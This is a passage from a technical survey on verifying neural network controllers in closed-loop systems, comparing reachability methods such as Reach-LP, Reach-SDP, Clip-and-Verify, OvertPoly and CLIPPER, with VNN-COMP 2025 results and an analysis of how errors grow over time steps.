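xᵢ' ≤ (Aᵢ + BᵢQ)x + Bᵢq.

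One coefficient now combines both effects of the state on xᵢ', so they can cancel. Computing the bounds for five time steps took 0.017 seconds with the closed formula for the largest value over a box, compared with 0.229 seconds for the same bounds with a linear programming solver.

The errors below are excess areas relative to a box around simulated states. The last column is the square root of one plus the error, which gives an average side length relative to that box.

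| Method | Time (s) | Error | Side length relative to samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and controller separate, CROWN | 0.023 | 654,556 | 809 |
| Plant and controller separate, intervals with splitting | 0.888 | 70,218 | 265 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 | 40 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 0.263 | 34 | 5.9 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.6 | 207 | 14 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 670 | 12 | 3.6 |

The first two rows show that splitting can take a lot of time and still leave a large error. The interval method split the states to find a tighter range for the controller's output, but this didn't remove the error that comes from allowing every action in that range at every state. The method took about 50 times as long as Reach-LP and had 44 times the error.

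Splitting worked well when the plant and controller were joined. Splitting into 16 cells reduced Reach-LP's excess side length from 39 to 4.9, a factor of about 8. If the grid was even, each cell was a quarter as wide as the whole set, so an error proportional to the cell's width would have fallen by a factor of 4, and one proportional to the width squared by a factor of 16. A result between the two is plausible because the network has kinks, and enclosing each cell's reachable set in a box before the next step generally adds an error proportional to the cell's width.

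The two partitioned rows use the same number of cells but different computing times. In the 670 seconds that Reach-SDP took, Reach-LP could have processed about 40,000 cells, a grid of 200 by 200. Even if its error fell only in proportion to h, Reach-LP should have matched Reach-SDP's error of 12 with about 60 cells, in about one second.

A simple rule gives the dimension at which this would change. Suppose a tighter relaxation takes c times as long per cell and divides the error by k. The cheaper relaxation, if it has order p, needs k^(n/p) times as many cells to catch up. Tightening therefore wins if

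c < k^(n/p).

Without partitioning, Reach-SDP took about 2,500 times as long as Reach-LP and had about a third of its excess side length, so c ≈ 2,500 and k ≈ 2.9. With two state variables and order one, k^(n/p) is only 8.4, so splitting is about 300 times faster. If c and k stayed the same in higher dimensions, Reach-SDP would be faster with 8 or more state variables at order one, and with 15 or more at order two, but in practice both c and k would change. The time for a semidefinite program also rises steeply with the size of the network. With ten hidden layers of five neurons, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds, and Reach-LP less than 0.75.

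Everett and colleagues also tightened Reach-LP's sets by using polytopes with more sides, up to 35 instead of the four sides of a box. The computing time grew in proportion to the number of sides. The added time is modest in two dimensions, but a close-fitting polytope in twelve dimensions can need a huge number of sides.

More general tools have since replaced Reach-LP, which was designed for linear plants and uses a semidefinite relaxation of the plant to extend to polynomial ones. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues apply to whole closed loops, also handles nonlinear plants and doesn't need a fixed grid. Everett and colleagues ran their tests on a single desktop processor, so the absolute times are out of date. The ratio between the two relaxations' times is still informative, although better semidefinite solvers or a GPU could change it too.

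### Clip-and-Verify

A verifier can tighten its bounds without switching to a kind of relaxation that takes more computation. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) adds a step to α,β-CROWN that reuses linear bounds the verifier has already computed.

A linear bound that fails to prove a whole cell safe usually proves part of it safe. On the one-variable plant, linear bounds with slope 0 give x' ≤ 0.75x + 0.25 for x in [−1, 1]. If the unsafe set begins at 0.6, this bound fails, but it reaches 0.6 only where x is at least 0.467. Smaller values of x are already proved safe, so the verifier can shrink the cell to [0.467, 1]. Both neurons are stable there, so the next bound is exact, at 0.5, and proves the rest of the cell safe without a split.

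Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. With several state variables, the part still to prove can have slanted edges, and relaxed clipping encloses it in the smallest box, which a short formula gives. Complete clipping computes the range of each selected neuron's input over the remaining region itself, rather than over a box around it. With one linear constraint, the verifier must find the best value of one multiplier, like the β in β-CROWN. The bound is a piecewise-linear function of this multiplier, so the verifier can sort the breakpoints and pick the best one without a general solver. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

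In an example with two neurons, the network's output must not fall below zero, and plain CROWN gives a lower bound of −3.17. The verifier then computes a bound for the case in which the first neuron is off. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box enough to prove that the second neuron is off too, which raises the bound to −2. Complete clipping also finds the exact upper limit of the first neuron's input, which is 0, and raises the bound to 0. But the example fixes the slope of the lower line at 1. With slope 0, relaxed clipping would also have reached 0, so a better choice of slope can sometimes replace a tighter range.

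The results on lsnc, the competition's benchmark of Lyapunov-stable neural controllers, confirm that a large reduction in cases can save rather little time. Complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the total time for the 40 problems fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. The table also includes acasxu (aircraft collision avoidance), nn4sys (networks for computer systems) and a harder stability proof for a two-dimensional quadrotor. The last column is the total time divided by the number of cases.

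| Benchmark | Clipping | Cases (millions) | Time (s) | Time per case (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | None | 142.3 | 115 | 0.8 |
| | Relaxed | 92.4 | 99 | 1.1 |
| | Complete | 5.3 | 84 | 16 |
| acasxu | None | 7.2 | 281 | 39 |
| | Relaxed | 3.1 | 151 | 48 |
| | Complete | 1.5 | 169 | 110 |
| nn4sys | None | 4.4 | 1,581 | 356 |
| | Relaxed | 2.7 | 1,194 | 444 |
| | Complete | 2.1 | 2,846 | 1,329 |
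| Quadrotor | None | – | over 259,200 | – |
| | Relaxed | 2,630 | 209,504 | 80 |
| | Complete | 1,113 | 78,818 | 71 |

On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by a factor of 27, but the average time per case rose by a factor of about 20. Part of this increase comes from the extra work on each neuron, and part from time that doesn't depend on the number of cases, such as starting the verifier and computing the first bounds. The easier acasxu problems took about one second each, whether the verifier examined 12,600 cases or 6,400. If each lsnc problem has a similar fixed time, it accounts for about 40 of the 84 seconds. The GPU probably matters too, because it processes large batches of cases at once, so each case that clipping removed had taken very little time.

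The same pattern appears in general optimization software, so GPUs can't be the only explanation. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) tested the solver BARON with its methods for shrinking the search region switched off. Across four collections of problems, the number of cases rose by 261% to 1,180%, but the time rose by only 47% to 75%. Each problem had a 500-second limit, which may have hidden some of the increase in time.

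Fixed time matters much less on hard problems. The quadrotor proof took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. Complete clipping removed 58% of the remaining cases without making the average case slower, which shortened the proof. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within the three-day limit. For a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours. The modest gain on lsnc therefore understates the value of tightening for difficult stability proofs.

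On nn4sys, complete clipping was a bad use of time. It removed only a fifth of the cases that relaxed clipping left, and the total time more than doubled. All three versions verified the same 194 problems.

Tightening only some neurons can be better. On a set of image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues tried complete clipping on every unstable neuron, and then only on the 20 per layer whose relaxation seemed to loosen the final bound most. Tightening all unstable neurons reduced the average number of cases from 342 to 278 but raised the time from 15.1 to 22.7 seconds. Choosing 20 neurons per layer at random took 18.1 seconds. On lsnc, by contrast, each increase in the share of neurons tightened made the verifier faster, from 13.4 seconds with none to 7.7 seconds with all.

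The implementation can matter as much as the mathematics. On one hard acasxu problem, Zhou and colleagues replaced their sorting method with a standard linear programming solver. Limited to ten iterations, the solver produced bounds of similar accuracy but took 2.47 seconds per round instead of 0.0028. Taking almost 900 times as long would have made the same tightening too slow to be useful.

### When each option wins

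Bounding the plant and controller together should come before either option, because it takes no extra time.

After that, splitting uses time better than an expensive relaxation, such as a full semidefinite program, when there are only a few state variables. Modest tightening becomes worthwhile with far fewer state variables. By the rule c < k^(n/p), a method that doubles the time per cell and removes 30% of the error is better than splitting from four state variables with order two, and from two with order one. Clipping and optimized slopes can have costs and gains in this range, which helps to explain why α,β-CROWN uses both along with splitting.

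The rule is less reliable over many time steps, because errors can multiply from one step to the next and k may therefore grow with the horizon. For example, computing exact neuron bounds saved time overall on Sosnin and Tsay's deep controllers. However, their comparison didn't include cutting the starting set into many cells and using linear bounds on a GPU, which advocates of splitting would choose.

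A fair experiment would run linear bounds, clipped linear bounds, semidefinite relaxations and mixed-integer programs on the same closed loops, with equally priced hardware and no limit on splitting. The researchers would record each method's error after one second, ten seconds, and so on up to a day. They would repeat this with 2, 4, 6 and 12 state variables, and with both ReLU and smooth controllers.

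In theory, the error on an even grid falls as the time to the power −p/n. Two relaxations of the same order should therefore give parallel lines on a log-log plot in such a test, and a longer time limit shouldn't change which one gives the smaller error. Adding state variables should shift the result towards the tighter relaxation, unless its time per cell grows faster than k^(n/p).

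## How verification time grows with the size of the network

In the worst case, verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but for any particular network, size is a poor guide to how long verification will take. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks without a plant. The tool PyRAT solved 14 of 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 8 of 12 for safety certificates of control systems, whose networks had at most about 4,000 parameters.

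### Encoding a logic puzzle in neurons

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on the solver Reluplex that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it, but a fast general method for finding violations would also solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast method.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Solving the puzzle means making each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", holds. One VNN-COMP benchmark, SAT ReLU, uses the same idea with a single hidden layer of c + 2v neurons for v variables and c clauses. The following construction has the same size.

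Let each input lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause above becomes the neuron

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃),

which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, as long as the inputs are whole numbers. To penalize inputs between 0 and 1, each variable gets two more neurons, combined as

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

This penalty rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so it is zero only at the two ends. The network's output f is the sum of the clause neurons plus c times the sum of the penalties. f is zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds.

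A 3-SAT puzzle can be encoded as a ReLU network whose output f is zero exactly when the input solves the puzzle, so proving that f stays above zero proves that the puzzle has no solution. A method that verified every ReLU network in polynomial time would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

SAT ReLU contains 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, with up to 100 variables. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100. Random puzzles of this size are probably far from the hardest ones, so this result doesn't conflict with the theory. PyRAT found all 50 solutions but proved only 9 of the other puzzles unsolvable, while nnenum found 35 solutions and also proved 9 unsolvable. Both tools did worse on the unsolvable puzzles, where a tool has to rule out every case instead of finding one input that works.

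### Approximate answers, few inputs and few neurons

Approximating the minimum of f is also hard. In the network above, rounding every input to the nearer whole number never raises f, because the penalty it removes is at least as large as any increase in the clause neurons. If the puzzle has no solution, at least one clause still fails after rounding, so f is at least 1 everywhere. The minimum is therefore either 0 or at least 1, and a method that could find it to within 0.4 would solve the puzzle. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 widens the gap to 1,000. So unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed error on all networks. A polynomial-time method could still give tight bounds on most trained controllers, because their weights were not chosen to encode a puzzle.

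The construction also needs one input for every variable, but a controller usually has few inputs. The kinks of k neurons in one hidden layer are k hyperplanes. By the same count as for lattice networks, these cut an n-dimensional input set into at most about kⁿ/n! pieces. Each further layer can cut every piece again, so L layers give at most about (kⁿ/n!)ᴸ pieces, and the network is linear on each. This bound is polynomial in the width for a fixed number of inputs and layers, but exponential in the depth.

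If the depth can grow, verification is NP-complete even for networks with a single input. Suppose the network repeatedly applies the tent-shaped function t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) to its input x. The starting value and each later one lie either above or below ½, and every possible sequence of "above" and "below" occurs for some x. A single number can therefore encode the true or false values of v variables, and later layers can check the clauses of a Boolean formula. But turning the values near ½ into exact zeros and ones requires slopes of about 2ᵛ.

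If a network has few inputs and no such steep slopes, its minimum is easy to approximate. Suppose that changing every input by at most d changes the output by at most Sd. If each of the n inputs ranges over an interval of length 1, evaluating the network at (S/2ε)ⁿ evenly spaced points gives its minimum to within ε. For S = 10 and ε = 0.05, two inputs need 10,000 evaluations and six need a trillion, however many neurons the network has. The guarantee requires a proven value of S. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives one, but it is usually far larger than necessary.

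Some networks with special structures, such as the lattice networks of Ferlez and colleagues, can be verified in polynomial time. For any ReLU network, verification time grows exponentially only with the number of unstable neurons, because fixing each of them as on or off makes the whole network linear. One linear program can then check each combination.

### Unstable neurons and the size of the input set

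A controller with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. If quick bounds prove that 280 neurons are stable over the starting set, the other 20 give at most 2²⁰ patterns, or 1,048,576. Checking them all takes about 17 minutes at a millisecond per linear program.

A smaller input set usually leaves fewer unstable neurons. In the first hidden layer, a neuron's input is z = w·x + b. Over a box with half-widths εᵢ, the neuron is unstable only if the value of z at the centre is closer to zero than

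Σ|wᵢ|εᵢ.

Halving every side of the box halves this threshold. If the neurons' values at the centre are spread evenly, about half of the 20 become stable, which leaves at most 1,024 patterns.

With n inputs, covering the original box takes 2ⁿ of these smaller boxes. For two inputs, that means four boxes with 1,024 patterns each, or 4,096 patterns in total instead of a million. For ten inputs, there are 1,024 boxes, and the total is again about a million. Under this assumption, splitting the box this way reduces the total only if the number of inputs is less than half the number of unstable neurons. The effect can be stronger in deep networks, because narrower ranges in one layer also narrow the ranges in the next.

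The Relusplitter benchmark at VNN-COMP tests the effect of unstable neurons by adding them without changing what the network computes. For example, a neuron that is always on can be written as z = m + ReLU(z − m) − ReLU(m − z), and both new neurons are unstable if m lies inside the range of z. The benchmark applies such changes to networks from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, which covers aircraft collision avoidance. nnenum solved all 186 ordinary ACAS Xu problems but only 24 of the 220 Relusplitter problems, of which α,β-CROWN solved 171. The comparison between the two benchmarks isn't exact, because Relusplitter also includes harder image classification problems.

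### Two studies of network size

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, found that verification time grew exponentially with network size. Their networks imitate model predictive control of a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage. To prove stability, they start with a version of the predictive controller that tolerates a known error in its actions. They then use a mixed-integer program to find the largest difference between the network's action and the predictive controller's. If that difference is within the tolerance, the stability guarantee also applies to the network. In one example, the controller tolerated errors of up to 0.1, and the action of a network with two layers of 50 neurons differed from the controller's by at most 0.073.

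Schwan and colleagues measured computing time while varying the number of hidden layers and the number of neurons per layer, using a commercial solver on 32 threads. The time rose exponentially with both. They recommend deep, narrow networks over shallow, wide ones because adding layers increases what a network can represent faster than widening existing ones does, so a designer can use fewer neurons for the same accuracy.

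Solving time also rose when the predictive controller planned further ahead, because the program includes one on/off variable for each of that controller's inequalities. A smaller network isn't always easier to prove stable. In a separate test on a double integrator, the stability proof failed for some networks with a single layer of 8 to 12 neurons, although it succeeded for other very small networks. Schwan and colleagues attribute these failures to chance in training.

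Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, found no steady trend in verification time as the network grew. Their verifier, OvertPoly, combines the plant and controller in a mixed-integer program, much as FABRIC does. They compared it with OVERTVerify, an older tool that gives tighter sets but is often much slower. They trained controllers with half, the same and double the standard number of neurons per layer for two plants with four state variables each. The plants were TORA, a cart with an actuator, whose controllers have three hidden layers, and Unicycle, a simple car model, whose controllers have one.

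| Plant | Neurons per layer | OvertPoly (s) | OVERTVerify (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 50 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| | 100 | 1.97 | 2.16 |
| | 200 | 3.04 | 2.91 |
| Unicycle | 250 | 1,308 | 9,294 |
| | 500 | 1,165 | 4,782 |
| | 1,000 | 2,952 | 13,927 |

On Unicycle, the medium network took the least time to analyze with both tools. On TORA, the time stayed flat or rose slightly, although the largest network has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. There was only one network of each size, so chance in training could explain the irregular order. The Unicycle times measure only how long the tools took to compute the reachable sets. The final sets had volumes of 23 to 54, so they cannot have fitted inside the goal region, which has a volume of about 0.03.

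Retraining the controller affected verification time much more than resizing it did. OvertPoly took 562 seconds to verify the standard TORA controller, which has three layers of 100 neurons. It verified the retrained controller, which has the same layer sizes, in two seconds, about 285 times faster.

The two studies probably disagree because their input sets differ greatly in size. Schwan and colleagues compare the two controllers over a large operating region, where many neurons can switch. The Unicycle problem starts from a tiny box, where the speed varies only from 1.5 to 1.51. In one run on the standard Unicycle controller, only 5 of its 500 neurons were unstable. When few neurons are unstable, adding more neurons may hardly enlarge the search.

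The running time doesn't depend only on the number of unstable neurons, though. On the standard TORA controller, Akinwande and colleagues replaced a simpler bounding method with CROWN, which cut the number of unstable neurons from 126 to 53. The maximum number of activation patterns fell by a factor of about 10²², but the running time fell by only 13%, presumably because the solver had never needed to examine most of those patterns. On Unicycle, the verifier took more than half an hour even though the controller had only five unstable neurons, so most of the time was probably spent on the plant and on linking ten time steps in one program.

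Akinwande and colleagues also tried a more compact encoding of the plant, which needs far fewer on/off variables. This reduced the time by 32% on TORA and 16% on Unicycle. They concluded that the number of these variables is not the main cause of long solving times.

### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2025

ACAS Xu is the standard benchmark for measuring progress on small networks. Its 45 networks advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, one for each advisory. The system gives the advisory with the lowest output. The benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 problems.

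Fifty hyperplanes cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million regions, so the six layers of these networks could create up to about 10³⁸ regions. If verifiers had to examine more than a tiny fraction of them, none would finish in a practical amount of time.

In 2017, solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. At VNN-COMP 2025, nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN typically took between six and nine seconds per problem, including about six seconds to start the program. nnenum starts in under a second and finished most problems within three seconds.

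Faster hardware explains part of this progress, since nnenum had 64 virtual processor cores and α,β-CROWN had a GPU, but the method also matters. NNV, which relies mainly on sets that take longer to compute, solved only 110 of the problems within the limit on a machine that cost as much to rent.

All 45 networks have the same number of neurons and parameters, so differences in time between problems can't be due to size. nnenum took about a minute on two of the problems, roughly 50 times as long as on the easiest. Difficulty also depends on the tool. On one problem with a violation, NeuralSAT took 114 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took less than seven.

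### The largest networks verified alone

The table gives results for seven of the 25 benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2025. α,β-CROWN won the competition, and PyRAT came third.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of small controllers | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | no result |
| Safety certificates for control | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
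| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 185 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 83 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 86 of 200 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

The results for VGG-16 do not mean that large networks are easy to verify in general. Some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel of the image to change, which leaves most neurons stable. The time limit also averaged 20 minutes per problem, compared with 100 seconds for the vision transformers. For the transformers, the benchmark organizers had removed every image that plain linear bounds could prove safe or that an attack could break, so only difficult cases remained.

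The safety certificates use tiny networks, but they are difficult to verify because the property has to hold over the whole state space, which is the largest possible input set. Kaulen and colleagues also list the plant's dynamics as part of these networks, which makes the networks closer to a closed loop than an image classifier is.

The number of parameters can also be a misleading measure of network size. Most of the 67 million parameters in the largest lattice network are zeros that its designer added so that general tools could read the network. Convolutional networks, by contrast, can have many more neurons than their parameter count suggests, because they reuse the same few weights across an image.

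These figures may already be out of date. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next competition's results for July 2026.

### Estimating the time in advance

An engineer can better estimate verification time by computing linear bounds once over the actual input set, which usually takes seconds. This gives the number of unstable neurons, which limits how large the search over on/off patterns can become. It also gives the shortfall, the amount by which the bound misses what the proof requires.

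Suppose the shortfall is s and each split improves the bound by g in both of the resulting cases. The verifier then has to split s/g times along every branch, which produces

2^(s/g)

cases. If the bound misses by 0.5 and each split recovers 0.05, there are 1,024 cases. If it misses by 1, there are about a million. Halving the shortfall reduces the number of cases to its square root, so a slightly tighter first bound can save a great deal of time on a hard problem and almost none on an easy one.

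This formula doesn't include the number of neurons or parameters. Both can still affect the time, because a large network takes longer to bound in each case and a deep one tends to have looser bounds. But if the first pass proves the property, the verifier needs no splits, even for a network with 138 million parameters.

Real splits are less regular than the formula assumes. Some improve one case much more than the other, and the gain from each split can change as the search goes on. Splitting a few cases first gives a rough estimate of g. In a closed loop, part of the shortfall may come from the plant's equations, and splitting neurons doesn't remove that part. To reduce it, the verifier has to split the set of states or describe the plant more precisely, even when the controller is small.

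## How errors build up over time steps and state dimensions

A closed loop is harder to verify than its network alone because each computed set becomes the starting set for the next step. Each step must therefore enclose the excess from earlier steps and add its own error, whereas excess in a bound on the network alone counts only once. Nonlinear plant dynamics add further relaxation error, which can exceed the controller's when the controller is small.

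### Five steps of the one-variable plant

Under its two-neuron controller, the one-variable plant x' = x + u really halves its state at every step. From the starting set [−1, 1], the computed widths develop very differently:

| Step | Separate intervals | Linear bounds, slope 0 | True width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 2 | 0.125 |
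| 5 | 15.2 | 2 | 0.06 |

Interval bounds are 3 times as wide as the exact range after one step and 243 times as wide after five. Linear bounds with slope 0 are twice as wide as the exact range after one step and 32 times as wide after five. With slope 1, the linear bounds are exact at every step.

Suppose more generally that a method adds an error c at each step and multiplies the error it inherits by L. After T steps, the total is

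c(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1).

If each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error c, the total never exceeds 10c when L is 0.9, but reaches about 1,160c after 50 steps when L is 1.1. In the second case, halving c allows only about seven more steps before the error reaches the same size, so extra computation is much more valuable if it brings L below 1. L depends on the verification method as well as the plant. For example, the one-variable system halves the distance between any two states at each step, but interval arithmetic multiplies the width of the computed interval by 1.5.

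Splitting can lower L only if the verifier repeats it. If the verifier cuts [−1, 1] into 100 cells at the start and uses interval arithmetic on each, every cell's width grows by half at each step while its centre moves towards zero, and the final set has a width of 0.21. If it instead merges the cells into one interval after each step and cuts that into 100 new cells, the total width shrinks by a factor of 0.51 each time and ends at 0.07. Both methods compute 500 one-step bounds.

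### Wrapping error

Merging the cells adds no error in one dimension, where the true set is an interval. With two or more state variables, the true set may not be a box, and enclosing it in one before the next step then adds wrapping error.

If a system rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, an upright square of starting states keeps its size. After one step, though, the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. The next step rotates this box rather than the square, so the box needed to enclose the result is larger by another factor of √2. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the sides of the computed box are 16 times as long as the square's.

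Every box in this sequence is the tightest possible for its own step, so optimizing each step exactly wouldn't help. Shorter time steps make the result worse. Each turn by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees multiplies the side lengths by cos θ + sin θ, so a full turn in 36 steps of 10 degrees makes the sides about 200 times too long.

A controller that pulls the state strongly towards its target can offset this growth. In the 45-degree example, if the system also shrinks every distance by 40% per step, the computed boxes shrink by 15% per step. If it shrinks distances by only 20%, the boxes grow by 13% per step, even though every trajectory converges.

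The worst case becomes more severe as state variables are added. With n variables, a rotation can lengthen the sides of a box by a factor of up to √n per step. For twelve variables, that factor is about 3.5, which multiplies the box's volume by about three million. Most plants mix only a few variables strongly in one step, so their wrapping error grows far more slowly.

### Restarting from a box or carrying the dependence

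Restarting from a box at every step is called concrete reachability. The alternative, symbolic reachability, writes each later state as a function of the starting state and computes numerical bounds only at the end. In the rotation example, eight turns of 45 degrees return every point to where it started, so the symbolic result is exact.

Keeping the bounds symbolic across time steps removes wrapping error but not relaxation error. In the one-variable plant, a relaxation with slope 0 gives x' ≤ 0.75x + 0.25. Substituting this bound into itself any number of times still allows x = 1, so the symbolic bound is no better than the concrete one.

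Analyzing more time steps together can make a mixed-integer program much harder to solve, but with linear bound propagation it only makes the backward pass longer. Over 50 steps, tracing the state at every step back to the start takes 1,275 one-step passes, compared with 50 if each state is traced back only one step.

When a controller is large, it is difficult to verify even a few control steps together. Akinwande and colleagues describe earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak on an emergency braking system whose controller reads camera images. Cai and colleagues joined several control steps into a single network and bounded it with α,β-CROWN. Joining more steps let them prove more starting states safe, but they could not join more than three, which left 3,868 of 10,000 cells undecided even though the system has only two state variables.

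A common compromise is to carry the dependence for several steps and then restart from a box. Over 24 steps of the 45-degree rotation, restarting at every step makes the sides 4,096 times too long, while restarting every third step makes them 16 times too long.

Wrapping error can still enter a symbolic calculation indirectly. To draw a line above or below a neuron's activation function or a sine, the verifier needs the range of the input to that function at that time step, which it usually gets from a quick concrete run. If the boxes in that run are far too large, the lines will be loose as well.

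### Shapes that fit better than boxes

A verifier can also reduce wrapping error by storing each reachable set in a more flexible shape. Five choices are common, although the last describes the plant's equations rather than the set of states.

| Representation | What the verifier stores | Where it loses tightness | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Two limits per state variable | Rotated or curved sets | Very little |
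| Zonotope | A centre and a list of generators | Curved or asymmetric sets | Generators added at every step |
| Polynomial zonotope | Generators scaled by products and powers of shared factors | Merged terms and approximation errors | The number of terms |
| Taylor model | A polynomial in the starting state, plus an error interval | The error interval | Coefficients, especially with many variables |
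| Polyhedral enclosure | Flat pieces above and below each of the plant's functions | The grid spacing, and the box at each restart | Grid points for functions of many variables |

Zonotopes handle rotation well because a linear map only has to transform the centre and the generators. But each unstable neuron can add a generator at each step, so 20 such neurons can add 1,000 generators over 50 steps. Tools therefore merge some of the generators into a simpler shape, which brings back some wrapping error.

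Zonotopes are also convex, so they fit curved sets badly. Suppose the possible states are the points (a, a²), with a between −1 and 1. This curve has no area, but every convex set that contains it has area at least 4/3, and the smallest box that contains it has area 2. A polynomial zonotope represents the curve exactly, because it can use the factor a in one coordinate and its square in the other.

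Taylor models can also follow curves, but their size grows quickly with the number of state variables. A full polynomial of degree 4 has 70 coefficients with four variables and 1,820 with twelve, and the verifier needs one polynomial for each state variable. Tools can save work by dropping small terms and widening the error interval to compensate.

### Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials

Polynomial zonotopes are exact for sums and products, but a sigmoid or tanh must be replaced by a polynomial and an error term. Most tools use a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function closely near one point. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that Taylor polynomials can fail badly on wide sets.

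A Taylor series converges only at points closer to its centre than the function's nearest singularity in the complex plane. For the standard sigmoid expanded about zero, that singularity is at distance π, and for a steeper sigmoid it is closer. The sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1, but on [−4, 4] its Taylor polynomial has a maximum error of 0.82 at degree 4 and 2.1 at degree 8. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function over the whole interval, have maximum errors of 0.031 at degree 4 and 0.0018 at degree 8.

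The gains in closed loops were much smaller. Xie and Alanwar kept everything else in their verifier the same and measured the widest starting set each method could follow to the end. At degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials allowed sets 1.02 to 1.67 times as wide as the other method did on plants or controllers with non-polynomial functions. On polynomial plants, the two methods gave identical results.

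On the competition problems tested, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions both proved the property from the published starting set, with bounds that agreed to eight digits. They differed only on much larger sets. For TORA, a cart with a rotating actuator, the Taylor version with a sigmoid controller reached the tenth step from starting sets up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. Splitting the starting set can also substitute for the Chebyshev version, and takes fairly little extra computation. On a damped oscillator, cutting a starting set in two let the Taylor version match the Chebyshev one in about twice the time.

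Wrapping error explains much of why the gains are large on a single function but small in closed loops. Both versions carry their error terms from step to step in an axis-aligned box. For one family of plants, simulated trajectories contracted to a point, but both computed sets diverged once the box was about 1 wide. Xie and Alanwar suggest carrying the errors in a rotated frame instead, but leave this for future work.

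### OvertPoly's polyhedral enclosures

Before OvertPoly can solve its mixed-integer program, it has to bound the plant's nonlinear functions by flat surfaces. Akinwande and colleagues illustrate this with Unicycle, where one equation contains v cos θ, with v the speed and θ the heading. OvertPoly bounds this term in three stages:

1. It cuts the range of θ wherever the curvature of cos θ changes sign. On a piece that curves upwards, it places chords above the function and tangents below. On a piece that curves downwards, it does the reverse.
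2. It puts the bounds on v and cos θ on a common grid and computes limits on their product in each grid cell. Each grid point takes the loosest limits of the cells around it.
3. It divides the cells into triangles and joins the limits at their corners, which gives one surface above the product and another below.

The mixed-integer program represents the state as a weighted average of the corners of one triangle and uses on/off variables to select the triangle. A grid with five points per axis has 16 cells and 32 triangles in two dimensions. With four variables, the same spacing gives 256 cells and up to 6,144 simplices, the four-dimensional counterparts of triangles. OvertPoly therefore bounds each term over only the variables that appear in it. It can also number the triangles in binary, so 32 triangles need five on/off variables instead of 32.

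Concrete reachability takes two optimizations for each state variable at each time step, one for the variable's lower bound in the next box and one for its upper bound. For symbolic reachability, OvertPoly links several steps and leaves out equations that cannot affect the variable it is bounding.

### CLIPPER

CLIPPER (Akinwande and colleagues, September 2026) keeps OvertPoly's grids but replaces the mixed-integer program with linear bound propagation, which requires a single plane above each of the plant's functions and another below.

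It can choose any slope a for the upper plane. If U(p) is the upper limit at grid point p, the plane a·x + b is valid when

b = max over all grid points p of [ U(p) − a·p ].

For x² on [0, 2], with grid points at 0, 1 and 2, the upper limits are 0, 1 and 4. A slope of 2 gives b = 0 and the bound 2x, the tightest straight line, while a slope of 1 gives b = 2 and the looser bound x + 2. Both bounds are sound, so CLIPPER can improve the slope by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for neurons.

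A single graph covering every time step combines these planes with the bounds on the neurons. A backward pass through the graph tracks dependence on the starting state through both the plant and the controller. The controller can use any activation function with linear bounds, whereas OvertPoly requires ReLUs.

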